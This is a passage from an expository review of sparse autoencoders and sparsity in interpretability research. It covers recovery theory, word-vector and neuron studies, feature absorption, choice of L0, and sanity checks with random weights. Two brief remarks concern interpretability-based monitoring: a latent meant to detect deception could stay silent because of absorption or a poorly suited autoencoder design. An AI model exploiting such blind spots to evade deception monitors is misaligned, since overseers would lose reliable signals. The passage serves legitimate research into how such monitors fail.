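Three features in two dimensions show both how recovery works and how it fails. Suppose each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves (1, 0, 0), which correctly gives the strength of each feature. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out and the activation is zero, the same as if no features were present.

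*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in between. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, so it understates the strongest feature and misses the other two. A better method wouldn't fully solve this, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activations, and a search for the sparsest code would return those instead of the true strengths.

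Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder without an L1 penalty recovers the true features when they are so sparse that an input almost never contains more than one. They assume that overlapping features always interfere negatively, as in the example. This level of sparsity is extreme, since a sentence can easily be in French, about law and in the past tense at once.

Older results about sparse coding are more encouraging, but they assume we already know the features' directions. Suppose there are d possible features, of which at most k are present at once. Searching for the code with the lowest L1 norm that reproduces the activations can recover every such combination exactly if the number of neurons is at least some constant times k log(d/k). The number of neurons needed therefore depends much more on k than on d. With k at 10, raising d from 10,000 to a million increases it by only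 about two thirds, while doubling k nearly doubles it. If we replace the search with a single fixed linear formula, the number needed grows roughly with the square of k.

These guarantees also require every small group of directions to be close to right angles. Nobody can check this in a large autoencoder: with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible groups. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ask only about groups that occur in the data, and they don't assume that the directions are known. They prove that two separately trained autoencoders will find nearly the same latents if

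- both reconstruct the activations accurately,
- latents that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and
- the combinations of active latents vary enough, so that no two latents always occur together.

The last condition makes intuitive sense because if every French text in the data were also a legal text, nothing in the data could separate the two concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that also covers layers with more features than dimensions. That result, too, requires a limit on how many features each input contains.

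If two autoencoders disagree, they can't both have found the true causes, though agreement wouldn't show that either had. Nelson and colleagues matched up the latents of two autoencoders, then measured agreement as the share of latents active in either that were active in both. On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions, agreement between standard autoencoders was only 11%. Allowing negative activations and refining the code in several steps raised it to 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, agreement was 40% before the same changes and 38% after. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

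A more powerful method might recover more features, but Bricken and colleagues warn that it could find features the language model itself cannot access. They chose an autoencoder partly because its encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

### From photographs to self-explaining networks

Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a set of small patterns that they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. Their objective combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder. The method learned short edges, each at a particular position and angle, much like the patterns that excite "simple cells" in the visual cortex. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) places this work at the start of the research that led to today's sparse autoencoders.

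The result was impressive because nobody had programmed the method to look for edges. But Olshausen and Field compared the patterns with brain cells, and didn't test whether people could understand them. Edges are also a favorable example for the argument, since they are common causes of what we see in photographs and we already have a word for them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the idea to explanations in 2018. Their self-explaining network computes a set of concept activations, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a relevance for each, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The score for an answer is θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …, so a person can read off how much each concept contributed. The relevances depend on the input, and training penalises them for changing quickly between similar inputs. The full objective is

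classification error + λ × instability + ξ × autoencoder loss.

The sparsity penalty has no separate term here. The appendix lists a "sparsity strength parameter" ξ of 0.00002, so the penalty is presumably part of the autoencoder loss.

The sparsity penalty was meant to limit the number of concepts per input and to keep those concepts from overlapping, but it serves the first purpose more directly. If the penalty is L1, it is the same for one unit with activation 1 as for two identical units with activation 0.5, so it doesn't discourage duplicates. An L0 penalty would rise from 1 to 2. The experiments also don't show what sparsity contributed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied λ and reported the effects on stability and accuracy, but they used the same ξ throughout.

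### The limits of attention

The second reason to want sparsity, which doesn't depend on causes in the world, is that it gives people less to consider at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that we need to split networks into parts so that we can reason about them "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly keep the total number of concepts small to make explanations easy to understand. In one of their examples, the network mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation pointed to the blue background. That is easier to notice among five concepts than among 500.

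But a short list of active concepts is still hard to understand if the concepts themselves are muddled. Shortening the list can also require many more concepts. Suppose 20 properties are each present in half of all inputs. A code with one unit per property has 20 units, about ten of which are active at a time. A code with one unit per combination of properties has only one active unit at a time, so its explanations are as short as possible. But it needs 2²⁰ units, or about a million, and hardly anyone could learn what they all mean.

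The two reasons also require different experiments. Most tests of human understanding show people one unit at a time, so higher human interpretability scores for sparser units would support the argument about causes. Such tests can't show whether shorter explanations help. To test that, researchers would have to keep the concepts the same and vary how many each explanation lists.

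## Does training for sparsity produce concepts that people understand better?

Most published comparisons find sparse units more interpretable, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference sparsity caused. Few studies compare networks that differ only in how sparse they are, and imposing sparsity usually changes something else too, such as the number of units. In several studies, a model rather than people judged interpretability.

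### Sparse word vectors

Early tests used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns these lists by tracking which words occur near each other, so words with similar meanings get similar lists. But people usually can't tell what a high value in a given position, such as the 40th, means. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted such vectors into lists 10 to 20 times as long, in which more than 90% of the numbers were zero.

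In a word intrusion test, three judges answered 100 questions about the dense vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. Each question listed the four words with the highest values in one position of the vectors, plus an intruder that the judges had to find. All three judges did better with the sparse vectors, finding the intruder 71% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the dense vectors and 20% for guessing.

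Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, got a much larger difference. They trained an early kind of sparse autoencoder to turn vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 1,000, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers judged all 300 positions of each set of dense vectors, and 300 randomly chosen positions of each set of sparse ones. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. GloVe and word2vec are two standard sets of dense vectors:

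| Starting vectors | Dense originals | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The dense vectors scored 57% in the first study and close to chance in the second. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested the positions whose values varied most across the vocabulary, while Subramanian and colleagues tested every position. If so, the measured benefit of sparsity depends a lot on which positions researchers test.

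SPINE's lead over the older sparse method is also hard to attribute to sparsity. SPINE's training penalised any position whose average activation across the vocabulary exceeded 0.15, and pushed each activation towards 0 or 1. A word could therefore use about 150 of the 1,000 positions, which is no sparser than the vectors Faruqui and colleagues described. But the two teams tuned their methods differently. Subramanian and colleagues chose settings using an automated coherence measure known to correlate with human judgements, while Faruqui and colleagues used performance on a word-similarity task.

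The dense baseline is also a problem because nothing ties a word vector's axes to particular meanings, and anyone can rotate them without losing information. A score near chance shows that these axes are meaningless, but other axes in the same dense space might score higher. Subramanian and colleagues mention earlier work that rotated word vectors to make them more interpretable, but didn't include a rotated version in their test.

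A later human study with French words, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), compared SPINE with SINr-NR, another method designed to be interpretable. People found the intruder word about equally often with both, although SINr-NR had 4,708 dimensions and SPINE had 1,000.

### Pushing a language model's features onto single neurons

A language model's neurons are harder to change than word vectors, because the model computes with them. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between words and MLP layers that process each word's representation with a wide row of neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed how the neurons in the MLP layers activate.

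The SoLU function multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction that grows steeply with the input's size relative to the others. Large inputs therefore suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to put each feature on its own neuron.

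Three of the authors judged 60 neurons from each of ten models (a SoLU model and an ordinary one at each of five sizes), without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models with one to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of each difference is about 9 points, so a 25-point gap at four model sizes is unlikely to be due to chance. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a gap no larger than the standard error. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that people can't work out in two minutes.

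SoLU alone made the models predict text as badly as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, fixed this. But sparsity may account for only part of the gain in interpretability, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation and no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the model with both.

The normalisation may also have undone some of the sparsity. If SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, the normalisation can enlarge it again, and later layers can still read it. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features in their models were hidden in small activations this way. Their test couldn't have detected this, because it used only strong activations. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, particularly for networks whose training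 favours clean strong activations. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that SoLU made neurons' strongest activations easier to explain.

### Sparse autoencoders against neurons and other directions

A sparse autoencoder is used to look for better directions in a language model's activations without changing the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared autoencoder latents with four alternatives in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The alternatives were the layer's own coordinates, random directions, the directions along which activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and directions whose activations are far from a bell curve, found by independent component analysis (ICA). They scored 150 units of each kind in each layer. GPT-4 described each unit, GPT-3.5 predicted its activations from the description, and the score was again the correlation between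 predicted and true activations.

The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in early layers. By layer 4 they only matched ICA, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Even in the early layers, some latents scored low. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one early layer, which scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Half of the test passages produced strong activations and half were random, so a judge might do well just by telling the two kinds apart. The researchers therefore also tested with random passages only. All the scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially in early layers.

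None of the four alternatives is an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty, so the comparison shows that this method beats other methods but not that the penalty is the reason. Cunningham and colleagues did train one without the penalty for a different experiment, which measured how many units they had to edit to make the model name a different person in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to…". Editing a few sparse latents worked better than editing the same number of PCA directions, and the autoencoder without the penalty had no such advantage. This is good evidence that the penalty concentrated the relevant information in fewer units, but the experiment didn't measure whether people or models can understand those units.

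In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe individual units and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. The raters saw the text that activated each unit and the words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it. The autoencoders had 32,768 latents each, and the average number active per token (L0) ranged from 3 to 215 in different parts of Pythia-70M.

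| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on guessing a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap is 20 points for random units and 45 points for the units that mattered most in the profession task. This is encouraging for anyone who wants concepts that people can understand and the model uses. But the raters were machine learning researchers from a single Slack channel, and there is no right answer to check their ratings against. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described the topic of the text and overlooked its grammar, so raters may have given some confident ratings to units they had described incompletely.

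The comparison also depends on which neurons are used. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, even where the model applies no activation function, as in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Cunningham and colleagues had found that the coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, so including them weakens the baseline. Neurons inside the MLP layers, which do have an activation function, may be a stronger baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are. Calling neurons "dense" and latents "sparse" can therefore exaggerate the contrast, though the result doesn't show that people understand the two equally well.

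### Keeping the width the same

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran the cleanest test of sparsity so far in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, using the same data in the same order. The models differed in how many neurons each MLP layer had, from 256 to 16,384, and in how many could be active at once. The sparse models had a limit, K, of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons, and the dense models had no limit.

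Korznikov and colleagues then scored 100 random neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the text that most activated it, then used the description to judge whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new passages. The neuron was active in ten of them. Guessing would score 0.5, so the last column estimates how often GPT-4o-mini got the right answer without guessing.

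| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | at most 8 | 0.866 | 73% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 33% |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 21% |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 13% |

The sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same prediction error. This extra width could have made its neurons clearer even without sparsity, because features need to share neurons less in a wider layer. The study tests this with a dense model of equal width. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by 0.06, and limiting the wide model to eight active neurons raised it by another 0.20, so sparsity accounts for about three quarters of the total difference. Chance in the sampling of neurons is unlikely to explain the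 difference between the two wide models, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model and 0.61 to 0.72 for the dense one.

The narrower dense model predicts text about as well as the sparse model, but its neurons are even harder to interpret than the wide dense model's. This suggests that the sparse model's neurons aren't simpler only because it has learned less. The comparison with the wide dense model leaves that possibility open, because the wide model predicts text better than the sparse one.

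A follow-up experiment suggests that superposition is the reason. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the dense copy combined the roles of roughly 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

There is also some evidence that the sparse model uses the concepts its neurons seem to represent. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the next word, "eat", 95% of the probability the full model gave it. In 15 other prompts, the median number of neurons needed was 12. One of the 11 neurons seemed to represent hunger, and forcing its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely.

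However, a model did all the scoring. The only human evidence is that Korznikov and colleagues looked at 20 random neurons and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They knew that the neurons came from the sparse model, and they describe no similar inspection of dense neurons. The scoring task, which is to predict whether a neuron is active or silent, may also suit sparse neurons because they are nearly always silent. A dense neuron may have a clear meaning when strongly active but also respond weakly to much other text, and failing to predict those weak responses lowers the judge's score. Finally, children's stories contain few abstract ideas, and the researchers acknowledge that their model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

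Experiments on the same model show that adding sparsity afterwards isn't equivalent to training with it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one sparse layer's output, with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. Its directions matched the true ones only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. So evidence that training a network to be sparse gives clearer neurons doesn't necessarily apply to autoencoders trained on ordinary networks.

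### When only the final decision is sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the learned units as they were and changed how the network uses them. The last layer of their image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "quill", by multiplying the output of each of 2,048 units by a weight and adding up the results. They replaced this layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 units per class, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.0% to 72.2%.

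Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures representing five units that the network used for a class, along with the units' weights, but not the class name. They chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Each layer's figure comes from about 1,000 tasks.

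This evidence from people is strong, but it can't show that training for sparsity makes units easier to understand, because both versions of the network have exactly the same units. The sparse layer may have picked out clearer units from that set. It also made five units a much better guide to the decision. When Wong and colleagues let each layer use only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, the sparse layer's accuracy dropped by about 2 points and the dense layer's by 16. Someone could understand all five units from the dense layer perfectly and still predict its decision badly, because hundreds of other units also affect it.

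The experiment shows that a short explanation works better when the network's decision really depends on only a few things. It doesn't directly test the limits of attention, because people saw five units in both conditions.

### Where sparsity was not enough

In the studies so far, sparsity mostly helped. In *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019), it helped but left most of the problem unsolved. The paper's text classifier learns ten concepts without concept labels. For each concept, it picks out a short excerpt and decides whether the concept is present, then it predicts the topic from the ten yes/no answers. For a concept to make sense, its excerpts should resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts.

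The researchers compared three versions of the model. The first had no constraint on its concepts. The second had an L1 penalty, which equals the number of concepts present because every activation in this model is 0 or 1. The third had an extra classifier that predicted which concept each excerpt came from, and training rewarded excerpts that it classified correctly. To evaluate the versions, they trained a new classifier on excerpts from each finished model and measured how often it predicted the right concept.

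| Version | Encyclopedia entries | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 25.9% | 31% |
| L1 penalty | 44% | 56% |
| Training with a concept classifier | 82.4% | 78% |

The L1 penalty also lowered accuracy on the topics by one or two points, more than the concept classifier did. Bouchacourt and Denoyer conclude that a sparsity constraint isn't sufficient. This makes sense, since the penalty limits how many concepts are present but doesn't stop one concept from covering both football and interest rates.

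The size of the gap is less informative, because the third version was trained for almost exactly what the test measures and we should expect it to score highest. Also, because a classifier scored the concepts, the test measures how distinct they are. Two concepts that both mean "sport" would score badly even though a person would understand each immediately.

Sparse attention is a more serious failure, although here the connections between representations are sparse, rather than the activation of units. When a transformer processes a word, its attention weights set how much information to take from each of the other words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, pointed out that these weights usually apply to internal representations, which may already combine information from several words. For example, the representation at the position of "good"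 may also contain information from "not" and "very". Setting most of the weights to zero therefore doesn't necessarily show which input words mattered, as researchers had hoped it would.

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention identifies a small set of influential input words, using three text classification tasks. It would do so if each of the model's internal representations mainly reflected its own word, so they measured how strongly each input word influenced each representation. They found only a weak relationship between representations and their own words, with or without sparsity. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) adds that sparse attention agreed less than ordinary attention with other measures of which words mattered. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention a less plausible explanation of what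 a model does.

More recent work makes a narrower claim. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to remove most attention connections from a trained model without making its predictions worse. A few attention components then account for most of the model's behaviour on a given task, so researchers have fewer connections to inspect. The authors warn that the remaining connections don't completely explain the model's behaviour, and they measure simplicity by counting components, not by testing people's understanding. Barez and colleagues report a more direct benefit from removing weights between neurons. Training with few nonzero weights produces smaller circuits and neurons with fewer meanings, but it is unstable and hard to scale up.

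### How sparse should a code be?

Even if sparsity helps, more sparsity may not always help more. An autoencoder that can use only one latent per input needs a separate latent for every combination of properties. If there are more combinations than latents, some latents have to cover several combinations that have little in common. Interpretability might therefore peak at a moderate L0, and the peak would probably depend on how many latents are available.

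The experiments on SPINE fit the idea that the number of units matters. With 2,000 or more dimensions, the word vectors became easier to interpret but much worse at practical tasks, and with 500 they became harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every word in the vocabulary has its own dimension. Each dimension would be perfectly clear and each word would have an L0 of 1, but the vectors would no longer show that "cat" is more like "dog" than like "taxation". By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found similar automated scores for autoencoders of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than the layer had dimensions.

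Neither result isolates the effect of L0. Cunningham and colleagues did vary the strength of the sparsity penalty, and reconstruction got steadily worse as the codes became sparser, with no bend in the curve that would suggest a natural level of sparsity. This comparison did not measure how well people understood the concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models that could provide a better answer. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 in these models required about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the prediction error the same. In the widest and sparsest model, 23% of the neurons almost never activated. But the published interpretability scores cover only one sparse setting, with eight active neurons, so it's unclear whether 16 or 32 would have done as well.

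The human evidence also lacks a comparison across sparsity levels. When Paulo and Belrose tested people on the latents of a small language model in 2025, every autoencoder had an L0 of 32. Korznikov and colleagues have released all of their models, so other researchers could make the comparison by fixing the width, varying K from 8 to 64, and giving people the same intrusion task at each level.

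## Can sparse concepts score well on interpretability and still be wrong?

Sparse concepts can score well on interpretability and still be wrong in two ways. A unit's obvious description may be wrong about some of the inputs that activate it, even though the unit passes the usual tests. Sparsity training can cause this by itself. The description may instead be accurate but reflect a pattern in the text that the network never learned to use.

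### A penalty that prefers worse concepts

Suppose a network has processed 100 pictures of animals, 30 of them dogs, and represents "animal" and "dog" as separate directions. If an autoencoder has one latent for each direction, the "animal" latent is active on all 100 pictures and the "dog" latent on 30, so L0, the average number of active latents per picture, is 1.3. Another autoencoder could use one latent for animals that aren't dogs and a dog latent whose direction is the sum of "animal" and "dog". Only one latent is then active on each picture, so L0 falls to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activations just as accurately.

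An L1 penalty favours the same code. If every direction must have length 1, and "animal" and "dog" are at right angles, the combined latent needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) on each dog. The total activation is 70 + 30 × 1.41, or about 112, which is still less than 130.

The sparser code is harder for people to interpret correctly, because a latent for "animal except dogs" looks just like one for "animal". Someone who sees cats, horses and birds among the latent's top-activating examples will label it "animal" and expect it to be active on a spaniel. An automated test would probably miss the mistake. Suppose the 100 animals belong to a collection of 3,000 pictures, and a judge uses the label "animal" to sort 50 pictures that activate the latent from 50 random ones that don't. The random pictures will include an average of 0.5 dogs, so the judge will score about 99.5%.

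Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this problem feature absorption. They reproduced it with artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder found all four exactly. They then made one feature occur only alongside another, more general one, as "dog" occurs only alongside "animal". The general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent came to point in the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so longer training wouldn't remove it.

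*Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* reports absorption even when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. On artificial data, the post fixes this by making each latent use the same weights to detect a concept and to rebuild it. This plausibly works because an "animal except dogs" latent needs two different sets of weights. Its detection weights have to subtract "dog", but its rebuilding weights produce plain "animal".

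### Absorption in language models

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues studied one that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to complete phrases such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples to find a direction for each letter in the model's activations. They then looked for the autoencoder latent that best matched each letter.

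One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with how many S words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", and a second latent, for "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activated instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's S direction as the first latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

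Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represents and uses the fact that "short" starts with S, but anyone watching the "starts with S" latent would miss it.

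Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in sparser autoencoders and in those with more latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

Some divisions of a concept are harmless. One autoencoder had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and anyone can find both and combine them. Absorption is harder to handle because the exceptions look arbitrary, and you have to know about them before you can look for the latents that cover them. This is a particular concern when using a latent to detect deceptive behaviour, since it might stay inactive during deception because a more specific latent activates instead.

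### When the limit is too low

Absorption reduces the number of active latents without worsening the reconstruction. If an autoencoder can't use enough latents to reconstruct its input accurately, wrong concepts can even improve the reconstruction.

For example, suppose a collection has 10 pictures of a beach, 10 of a sunset and 10 of a sunset over a beach, and the rest show neither. A network represents these as (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). An autoencoder has exactly the right directions for "beach" and "sunset", but it can use only one latent per picture, so it misses either the beach or the sunset in each picture that shows both. The squared error is 1 for each of these pictures and 10 in total. Tilting the "beach" direction to (0.8, 0.6), so that it is partly about sunsets, reduces the total to 4, with an error of 0.36 for each plain beach and 0.04 for each picture with both. Training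 to minimize this error would therefore favor the mixed direction over the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed the same effect on a larger scale. They made artificial data from 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 found all 50. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features together in every latent and had a mean squared error of 2.73. They also built an autoencoder with exactly the right directions and an L0 of 5, and its error was higher, at 4.88. They prove that when L0 is below the true number, training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there.

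The mixture depends on which features occur together. In a smaller experiment, latents contained a positive amount of features that often occurred with their own, and a negative amount of features that rarely did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training still gave the right features, while starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

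These results undermine the common practice of preferring the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0. Researchers who did that here would reject the correct autoencoder, which has an error of 4.88, and keep the wrong one.

Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how similar the latents' directions were. Latents that mix the same concepts should have more similar directions. On artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders with an L0 near 200 also did best overall on more than 100 tests of whether a few latents can detect a known property of a text. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

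The figure 200 is less certain than the general warning. For one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. The best L0 may also vary by concept. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely. Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest first-letter latents in the same model at an L0 of 25 to 100.

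This doesn't contradict the results for the language model trained on children's stories, whose neurons scored well with at most eight active per layer. That model learned to make its predictions with that limit in place, whereas an autoencoder has to describe an existing network, which may have far more than eight concepts active at once.

### Different designs find different concepts

Even with a suitable L0, the concepts that an autoencoder finds depend on its design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compared the rules that common designs use to decide when a latent is active:

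| Design | When a latent is active | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard design) | Its input is above zero | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Its input is above a threshold learned for that latent | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | Its input is positive and among the k largest | Those that differ in angle and need the same number of latents each |

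A flat boundary works well for some concepts and badly for others. If a network represents temperature along a line from cold to hot, one threshold can separate "hot" from everything else, but no single threshold can pick out "lukewarm", which has other temperatures on both sides. TopK has a different problem. It uses the same number of latents on every input, but some concepts need only one dimension, while others, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, need at least two.

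Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that autoencoders systematically missed concepts that didn't fit their design. They also built SpaDE, a new autoencoder that found some of the missed concepts. So if researchers search a model with one autoencoder design and find no latent for deception, the model may still represent deception in a form that this design can't isolate.

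### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers usually judge autoencoders by their scores on standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found real concepts. (The first author also led the study of language models trained on children's stories.)

The researchers began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, the researchers tested BatchTopK, which applies its limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and Matryoshka, which arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

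In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, where 100% would be perfect reconstruction. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

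Korznikov and colleagues argue that features should be even harder to recover in real networks, because real features are correlated. But the artificial task may be harder in one respect. The guarantees for sparse coding require more dimensions as k log(d/k) grows, where k is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. With 20 of 3,200 features active, that expression is about 101, and the artificial data have 100 dimensions. If a real layer had 2,304 dimensions and 160 of 73,728 features active, the expression would be about 980, less than half the number of dimensions. Nobody knows the true numbers for a real layer, so we can't apply the 7% to 9% figure to language models. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without finding most of the features.

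In their second experiment, the researchers trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B with one part frozen at its random starting values. The frozen part was either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. If good scores require learned concepts, fully trained autoencoders should score much better than these.

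On the automated interpretability test, where guessing would score 0.5, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. The other tests gave these results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
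| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test takes the single latent that best separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures its accuracy. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

Korznikov and colleagues say that the partly random versions "match" trained ones, which slightly overstates their results. They trained each version three times, on three layers from two language models, and made 30 comparisons on each test. The fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. Training usually helps, but often by so little that a good score can't show whether an autoencoder's concepts are real.

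### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap et al. trained ordinary autoencoders on randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers of a similar size. In another, they kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the network, and randomised everything else. The third version was the model before any training. None of the three could predict text, so none had useful computations for an autoencoder to find.

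As a control, the researchers also gave every token in the fully trained model a new random embedding each time it appeared, so even two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated embeddings.

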